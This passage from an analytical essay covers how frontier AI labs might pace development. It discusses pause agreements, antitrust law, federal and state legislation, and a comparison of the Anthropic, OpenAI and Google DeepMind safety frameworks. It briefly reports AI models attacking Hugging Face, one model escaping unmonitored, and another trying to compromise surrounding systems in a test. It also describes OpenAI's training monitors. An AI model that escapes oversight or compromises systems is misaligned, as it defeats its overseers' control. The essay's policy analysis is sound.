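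The deal also needs a trigger, which could be a fixed date, an accident, or any signer's model crossing a capability threshold. Anyone can check a date, but it may come too early or too late. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. A capability threshold fits the danger better, but it relies on tests that labs mostly run on their own models. OpenAI held Astra back in August because it couldn't tell from its tests whether the model had crossed the threshold.

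Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that limits on AI development are harder to verify than arms control agreements. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, the chips and data have many innocent uses, and a lab that continues while the others pause could take the lead. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify each other's restraint, but adds that such regimes took decades to build.

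Embedded evaluators are the most developed answer so far. They check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator who can see the schedule of training runs and talk to staff has a good chance of noticing a large secret project in the same building. The chance is much lower if the project runs in another company's data centre or in a country that admits no evaluators.

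For those cases, inspectors would have to track the chips. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) argues that nobody could enforce a pause without monitoring the supply chain, which runs largely through the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. It also notes that Anthropic's report never mentions China, although a global pause would need the Chinese government's cooperation. A deal among American labs could still be worthwhile if their lead over Chinese labs is longer than the delay, but the deal would have to be short or let the labs withdraw if Chinese labs caught up.

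The rules for ending a pause can undermine the agreement. If any signer may resume training as soon as it suspects another of cheating, a rumour is enough to restart the race, but if signers must wait for a formal finding, a cheat can pull ahead while the others argue their case. Anthropic accepts that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but its report leaves all of these open. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared "safety bars", standards that a lab must meet before it continues. That would tie the end of a slowdown to safety, although labs in a hurry could end it early by agreeing on a low bar.

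### Whether antitrust law allows it

A well-designed deal might still be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors plainly agree to restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. A promise by four labs to delay their next products closely resembles such an agreement.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Making a pledge conditional may not help either. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of inviting collusion by using an earnings call to set out its terms for ending a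 price war with its only rival. A chief executive who announces "we will slow down if they do" is aiming for safety, not higher prices, but the company's lawyers would still worry.

Labs have safer ways to coordinate. Each lab can decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did in November. Labs can campaign together for a law, because the courts protect joint petitions to the government. They can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. A customer or competitor could still sue under antitrust law, and would be awarded triple damages if it won. The labs would need an exemption from Congress to be certain they were protected.

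Amodei wrote in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Others doubt that the labs need special treatment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities requires special protection or is ordinary safety cooperation, which existing law can already distinguish from collusion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks in the meantime.

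Whether antitrust law allows labs to coordinate probably depends on what they agree to. Existing law leaves room for shared testing methods, incident alerts and common rules for evaluators, since none of these keeps a product off the market. A joint limit on the speed of development carries the greatest legal risk, but it is also the only one of these measures that would directly slow the labs down. If Congress wrote an exemption, it could reduce the danger of a cartel by covering one named limit for a fixed period, having officials attend the labs' discussions and making the terms public.

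### What the leaders have offered

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter describes a typical trigger as the project having a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. If OpenAI kept this promise, two leading labs would have one less reason to rush.

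But OpenAI alone judges whether a rival is safety-conscious enough and close enough, and the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. By September 2026, one could at least argue that the clause applied. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as winning the race and beating OpenAI at its own game, and Pachocki expected AI systems to increasingly drive their own development over the next few years. Yet OpenAI kept competing, and the promise, whatever its formal status, has had no visible effect on the race. Pachocki's essay lists the company's three priorities and discusses how to slow down, but it does not mention the clause.

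Anthropic's offer of June 2026 is more cautious. The company wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, which is a forecast rather than a promise. It also depends on verification systems that don't yet exist, and on well-resourced labs in several countries stopping under the same conditions. Anthropic said one lab could pause immediately, but that this would be much less useful because it would mainly change who leads. Quartz reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder, described himself to CNN as driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. The company said its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would study verification, and that it would bring other labs and policymakers together to discuss it.

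Pachocki published his essay on 6 September, three days after OpenAI shipped Astra. He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". He says that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but not what would make it necessary or who would decide. He thinks the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against other people's AI. He doesn't accept this as an excuse for recklessness, but a lab could use it to justify almost any single training run.

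On the same day, OpenAI published measurements showing why he was worried. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had done less work than the humans.

Amodei followed six days later with a three-step plan. First, Anthropic would immediately accept embedded evaluators on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allowed. He said the steps need not happen strictly in that order.

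The offer got a friendly reception. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that the heads of some of the world's largest AI companies had joined the call, and Karpf names Altman and Elon Musk among those who responded favourably. They gave up nothing by approving. The evaluators are the part of the offer that has been carried out, and Amodei cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as advocating similar steps across the industry. Evaluators don't slow a lab down, but no lab could trust another's promise to slow without them.

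Anthropic's share prospectus, filed in October, is its most guarded statement, because on Mowshowitz's reading the evaluators are the only measure the company offers to adopt alone. A company can be sued if its prospectus misleads investors, so Anthropic's lawyers had good reason to promise as little restraint as possible. Five weeks later, Anthropic delayed a training run and announced the 14-day wait on its own. Its leaders were willing to do more than the prospectus committed them to, but investors and rivals can't count on them to do so again.

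*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signers promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a lab can sign it and keep racing without breaking it. The United States, China and Meta did not sign. Neither did Google, one of the five labs in the example, even though the pledge would have required almost nothing of it.

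### Putting the limits into law

A law solves several of these problems at once. It binds even a lab that would rather keep going while its rivals slow down, and companies that slow down because the law requires it are not colluding. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked for this general kind of government help.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's. Qualified outsiders would test every AI model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could be a federal agency or private firms under government inspection. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release. Developers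 would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

Amodei wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic had a direct interest in such safeguards because, as Goldstein recounts, the Commerce Department ordered it that same month to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two most recent frontier models.

The June plan centres on release. It gives the government no clear power over models that a company keeps for its own use, even though unreleased models attacked Hugging Face in July. Amodei's November outline covers more of the development process. It keeps risk assessments, testing and auditing, and adds a legal requirement for embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. If Congress passed all of it, the law would require most of what the labs have failed to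 agree on.

A federal law could also reduce restraint by overriding stricter state laws (preemption). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the legislative framework that accompanied the June essay, opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework. In November Amodei added that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that a company that obeys the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz, who is otherwise critical of the essay, strongly agrees with him on both points.

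OpenAI's own federal proposal would strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's body for testing frontier models. In a critique, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that the proposal lists obligations without stating what must be in place first for them to work. For instance, a duty to pass an independent test means little until there are enough qualified testers and they agree on the test. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, less than half a day of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The labs can easily outbid an agency of that size for the people it needs.

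Some members of Congress want to go much further than either company. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). Sanders repeated the demand in the Senate in early December, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). Reason also reports that Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban addresses the same danger as Amodei's speed limit, so a worried lab leader could find allies among its supporters, though Amodei rejects stopping AI development.

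Amodei asks for three bills by name, the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act. They cover exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and tracking where chips end up. They would not slow an American lab, but they could make a slowdown safer by preserving the American lead. Better chip tracking would also help inspectors look for hidden training runs.

### What the companies have paid for

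The labs' lobbying has been less consistent than their essays. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, and Google and Meta also objected to it. Amodei wrote two public letters about the bill and describes his feelings about it as mixed. The governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic later supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which require developers to disclose safety procedures and report serious incidents. Disclosure lets outsiders see what a lab is doing but doesn't delay a model, and Anthropic says transparency is no longer enough.

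Both sides of the debate over AI regulation have political funding. In August 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported the launch of Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws and supports candidates who favour lighter national rules. Its early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, and in June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's legislative proposals.

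On those early figures, the side that wanted lighter rules had about five times as much money. OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for mandatory safety bars within about a year of its president, Greg Brockman, helping to fund a campaign against state regulation. Brockman may have changed his mind, since he and Altman signed the November essay calling for common standards, or he may prefer federal rules. An employee who wants to know where a company stands should compare its essays with its lobbying disclosures and its executives' donations.

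### Whether the rules would serve the labs that ask for them

Critics suspect that leading labs want regulation because it would protect their position, and they can point to the timing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the June report came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Karpf notes that by September the company was preparing its listing and boasting of a $30 trillion market.

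The rules could plausibly help the leading labs in two ways. First, smaller companies would find the costs harder to bear. If testing a model costs $10 million (an invented figure), Anthropic could cover it with about an hour and a half of its third-quarter revenue, while a start-up with an income of $50 million a year would lose a fifth of it. Second, a freeze preserves the ranking of the labs, which benefits whoever is ahead. Amodei comes close to saying this when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

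The details of his proposals rebut part of the charge. The computing threshold would exempt a start-up that trains small models, and any company that can afford to train above it can probably afford the test. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. If the law used the same definition, the leading lab would have to wait while a lab in second place kept working. A company seeking protection would also be unlikely to insist on remaining legally liable. OpenAI, Google and Meta resisted SB 1047, which they would have had little reason to do if binding rules obviously benefited large AI companies.

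The charge is stronger against agreements that the labs negotiate among themselves. An antitrust exemption would let the companies with the most to gain from less competition decide together how much competition to have. Karpf mainly questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and that objection applies even if Amodei's concern is genuine. It supports giving the decision to a legislature or regulator, as Amodei says he wants. A lab can strengthen its case by backing rules that burden it more than its rivals, and by continuing to back them after it loses the lead.

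## Writing safety commitments that hold under pressure

A lab can set limits for itself even if it can't get its rivals or a legislature to set them. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. Drafting such a document gives a worried insider a chance to get early agreement that a dangerous model must wait. Executives may readily agree before such a model exists, but persuading them is much harder in the week of a launch, with a rival's model already on sale. By then, some of the people reading the document will want to find loopholes in it.

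### What a binding promise contains

"We will take appropriate measures if a model proves dangerous" commits a company to almost nothing, since the company decides what is dangerous and what is appropriate. A promise that binds needs a measurable trigger, a required response, a named decision-maker, a check by outsiders, a cost for breaking it and a slow procedure for changing it. An invented clause shows how these fit together:

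> If a model breaks into more than 5 of 20 test networks run by an outside evaluator, the company stops training it within 24 hours. Only the board's safety committee may restart training, and only after the evaluator has published its findings. Managers who continue training anyway lose that year's bonus. Any change to this clause takes effect 90 days after publication and does not apply to models already in training.

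If the commitment left out the 20 networks, staff could argue for weeks about whether the model is dangerous. The committee is there so that the manager in charge of the launch doesn't make the decision. The last sentence protects all the others, because the company could otherwise avoid breaking the promise by changing it overnight.

In 2026, OpenAI adopted a rule with some of these features for its own research, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors watch its most capable models during training and testing, and page the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Those teams are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the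 activity it monitors. However, the rule came only after the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that no such monitoring was running on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

### The three frameworks compared

The table applies the six tests to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (last updated April 2025), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026).

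| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four capability thresholds, one with numbers | "High" and "Critical" levels in three areas | Capability levels in four areas, mostly without numbers |
| Response | Delay in two competitive situations; otherwise publish the risks and the reasons for going ahead | Safeguards before release at High; stop development at Critical until a safeguard standard exists | Safeguards before release and some internal uses; adequate security before further development |
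| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's leadership, overseen by a board committee | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Outside check | Compulsory only for highly capable models with heavily redacted reports; a yearly check on procedure | Outside testing "when available and feasible" | Outside experts and governments where appropriate |
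| Cost of a breach | Investigation and correction | Investigation and correction | None stated |
| Changing the text | Board approves after consulting the Trust | Leadership approves on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | At least yearly review by unnamed corporate bodies |

All three companies have a trigger for AI that speeds up AI research, but they set it at very different levels. Anthropic's applies if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation doubles the rate of progress. Under Anthropic's definition of doubling, a year that would normally multiply effective computing power by 9 would instead multiply it by about 81. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A lab progressing at three times its old speed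 could therefore cross Anthropic's line and still fall well short of OpenAI's speed test. Google DeepMind's lower level applies when AI has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but the company doesn't specify a number.

People can also dispute whether a numerical threshold has been met. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold so that AI tools wouldn't trigger it if other factors slowed progress enough to keep the overall rate constant. METR found that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed within a year. That is a reason to ask whether the threshold has been met, but it doesn't settle the question, because the baseline is the fastest extended progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research, not the previous year.

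OpenAI has the toughest response on paper, since development can stop if a model is rated Critical. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse before a public release, but explicitly not before internal use or further development. For those, it requires only that the model's weights be secure enough.

Anthropic's policy is the clearest about who decides. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report. These reports, published every three to six months, set out the dangers of the company's models and whether their benefits justify them. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals posing similar dangers anyway, the board and the Trust must also approve the report, so people with no financial stake have a say when competition is influencing the decision most. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't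 name who decides. The company has described its Launch Review forum elsewhere, but an employee reading only the framework wouldn't know whom to hold responsible. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, judges it an improvement overall but calls its governance section thin.

Outside checks are weak in all three. Anthropic must commission an external review only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public Risk Report omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Trust can also request one. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, so their comments may come too late to affect the decision, but Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report. Another outside party checks each year whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its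 safety judgements were right.

None of the frameworks makes amendment slow. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it can announce and apply a change on the same day. The board has to consult the Trust but doesn't need its consent.

### How competition changed the wording

OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten a central promise to take account of what rivals do.

| | Earlier text | Later text |
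|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023: "only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | April 2025: if a rival releases a dangerous system, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
| Anthropic | October 2024: a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | February 2026: Anthropic will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |

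OpenAI's first framework (2023) scored each model's risk with safeguards in place and made no exception for competition. The 2025 version lets OpenAI lower its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI reasons that a reckless release raises the danger for everyone and limits how much its own precautions can achieve.

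Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 60%. OpenAI could let its own filters slip to 70% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk ought to prevent this, but it becomes easier to meet as the rival's filters get weaker, because people with dangerous requests can already take them elsewhere. The least careful lab therefore helps set the standard for the others. Because OpenAI must acknowledge a change, outsiders should at least find out when it uses the clause.

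In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said the revision set stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's assessment, welcomed the revision's attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but objected that the text mostly doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, arguing that it called for broader social responses. Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a social response doesn't excuse OpenAI from responding too.

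Anthropic's rewrite went further. Its promise to delay now covers only "highly capable" models (those past the automated-research threshold), and only in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it either can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it makes a conditional commitment to delay until its own precautions match theirs.

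Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover. The November training delay shows that it sometimes holds back voluntarily, but staff who wanted another delay in a close race could no longer cite a rule requiring one.

Anthropic's explanation is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. It now keeps its own plans separate from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't follow unilaterally. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) also promised more transparency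 and accountability in its decisions. The Risk Reports give outsiders more to examine than a bare promise to pause.

A footnote in the October 2024 version of the old promise already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The rewrite therefore turned an exception into the main rule, which is a substantial change but a smaller one than comparing the headline promises suggests.

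Critics blamed the companies for the competitive pressure they cited. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the race might not have escalated if the labs had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic has since backed several state laws, so the charge fits it less well than it fits companies that fought those laws. Chris Painter of METR raised a more practical problem, telling TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger can grow gradually and never reach a point that forces anyone to stop.

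Google DeepMind allows competitors' practices to influence its ordinary decisions. When it judges whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it may consider that similarly capable models on the market have weaker safeguards. It may also consider its security adequate if its measures match what others apply to comparable models. If every lab adopted that standard, each could justify poor security by pointing to the rest. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind doesn't promise to announce when a rival's weaker protections have influenced its decision.

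Smaller revisions can matter too. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, the set of protections for its more dangerous models, so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the dangers at this level came mostly from many users getting round a model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That may be right, but when a company changes a standard a week before first applying it, it is hard to tell whether the change was made so that the company could meet the standard. Other changes have tightened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust power to request external reviews and to approve the choice of reviewer. The policy has had nine versions in less than three years, five of them in 2026.

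### The first model to reach "Critical"

The hardest test of OpenAI's framework was GPT-6 Astra. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified the safeguards and security that such a model needs. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the threshold. Eleven days later it announced that it would revise the framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns. But the pause followed the Hugging Face attack and also covered other models, so the clause can't have been the only reason for it. OpenAI then continued some smaller-scale training under stricter controls.

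On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI formally designated the model as Critical under the existing thresholds and announced that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The company had taken 25 days to move from "may be Critical" to this position, with work partly paused in the meantime. By the time it made the designation, OpenAI had already decided what the safeguards should be and that Astra met them. A clause that applies when a company *finds* that a model is dangerous gives the company some control over when the clause takes effect. A stricter version would apply as soon as the company can't rule the danger out.

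OpenAI did publish evidence for its decision. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. About one attempt in twelve still worked on Astra, although OpenAI has further layers of defence behind the model. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, with production safeguards switched off, Sol tried to compromise the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The framework states no minimum refusal rate, so outsiders couldn't tell whether Astra passed narrowly or easily, or would have passed with almost any score. The critic of the 2025 text had pointed out this gap.

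Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. OpenAI described the fullest form of this documentation as an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

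### How well companies keep their word

Public promises of this kind go back to July 2023, when seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including security testing, protecting model weights and sharing information about risks. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments.

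OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Because the study counted only public evidence, a company with excellent but secret security would also score zero. Still, outsiders couldn't confirm that most companies had kept this promise, which is itself a problem when nobody enforces the commitment.

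At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted 12 developers with published policies, some of which hadn't signed at Seoul. So several signers failed to publish a framework on time, which was the easiest part of the pledge to check. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft in time for Paris but missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months.

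The promise to stop is harder to reconcile with the later frameworks. Anthropic says in its 2026 policy that it cannot commit unilaterally to its own recommendations for keeping risk low, and OpenAI may, under some conditions, lower its safeguards when a rival has none. Neither company has necessarily broken the Seoul pledge, because each sets its own thresholds and can change them. But a promise to stay below a threshold means less if the company can move that threshold when it gets close.

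The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies more broadly, with independent experts reviewing evidence on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance and other areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. None of the eight scored above a D on "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling systems more capable than people. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and the grades rest on the experts' judgement, so the index is better for comparing companies than for measuring how many promises they kept.

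Companies sometimes report their own breaches. In a public log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls under the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without clearly updating the policy, left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests around the safety margin it had promised. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It also concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

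### When the promise becomes a legal duty

California made these documents legally binding for some developers with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new text and their reasons. All developers covered by the act must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The act also protects some whistleblowers.

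The law lets the company decide which risks are acceptable, but makes it illegal for a developer to publish a threshold and then ignore it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The state also gathers evidence about AI risks that it can use to write better rules later.

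New York and Illinois have followed with their own state laws, so a company that wants to drop its framework now has three to consider. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties.

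Enforcement of SB 53 is at an early stage. The first prominent accusation under the law came from a watchdog group, the Midas Project, in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The table in OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of such a model, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had gone ahead without them. OpenAI replied that it intended the requirement only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, but acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The same row of the table mentions long-range autonomy in the description of the risk but not in the list of safeguards. Because of this ambiguity, a regulator would have to establish what OpenAI had promised before it could prove a breach.

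The fines are also small. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes. The six-week delay estimated earlier would cost a lab of that size about $800 million. If breaking a promise saved that much and the state had an even chance of proving the breach, the penalty would have to exceed $1.6 billion to make the breach unprofitable. The bad publicity, lost customers and further lawsuits that a finding might bring probably deter labs more than the fine does.

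### The cost of being precise

If the law requires companies to keep their safety promises but not to make good ones, a careful lawyer will advise promising less. Suppose a lab writes "we will stop training if the model breaks into more than 5 of 20 test networks." If it carries on training after that happens, the attorney general has a simple case to prove. The lab has much less to fear if it writes "we will apply proportionate mitigations" instead. Anthropic's lawyers had the same incentive to promise less when they drafted its share prospectus.

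Labs were under pressure to word their commitments vaguely before the law existed. When Anthropic tested its models three days late, it had a breach to report only because it had promised to test at a set interval rather than "regularly". Fear of legal consequences also can't fully explain looser wording. Anthropic dropped its list of prespecified tests in 2024 partly because such tests can miss new dangers, and in 2026 it found that its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models.

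Labs can also separate what they promise voluntarily from what the law can enforce. Anthropic's policy states that the company addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents, and OpenAI has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers risk tiers, incident reporting and the procedure for changing the text. They have a legitimate reason to do this, since SB 53 covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, whereas OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms involving thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. But if only the compliance document counts as the framework SB 53 refers to, a company could break its more ambitious promises without breaking the law.

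An insider drafting a safety commitment can be precise about procedure. Nobody yet knows which test score marks the point where a model becomes uncontrollable, but a company can say exactly who will see the results and by when. Anthropic, for example, must share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, and must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed. Rules like these are easy to check and take little effort to follow, so lawyers have less reason to resist them. They don't prevent a company from going ahead with a dangerous model, but they make it harder for a few executives to do so without anyone else knowing.

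Lawmakers could reduce the reward for vagueness by requiring a minimum level of detail in companies' frameworks, so that a company that names a threshold is no more exposed than one that would prefer not to. Singer and colleagues include the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it starts to implement the law. They also say the state needs more capacity to evaluate what companies submit. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

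## Using a board to overrule management: OpenAI and Google DeepMind

A safety commitment depends on someone being able to make the chief executive keep it, and the law gives that power to the directors. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, lets a majority of the board dismiss a chief executive without proving misconduct. The board must also approve a merger or a sale of most of the company's assets, so a majority can block either. A single director can do much less, but can demand company records for a purpose connected with the job and go to court if managers refuse.

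None of these powers can make employees stay. For a dismissal to last, the directors need reliable information from inside the company, executives who will run the company and defend the decision, and reasons they can publish. They also need staff and investors who can't or won't reverse the decision. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman but very little of what they needed to make the dismissal last.

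### Five days in November 2023

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business at the time, and its directors' duty was to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Microsoft was the largest investor but had no seat on the board. The board's six members were Altman, Brockman (who chaired it), the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

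Sutskever started the process. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In an earlier deposition, he said it hadn't seemed feasible until several directors left and Altman's friends no longer clearly had a majority. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Many of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors because he feared that if Altman heard of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear" (quoted by Marketing AI Institute).

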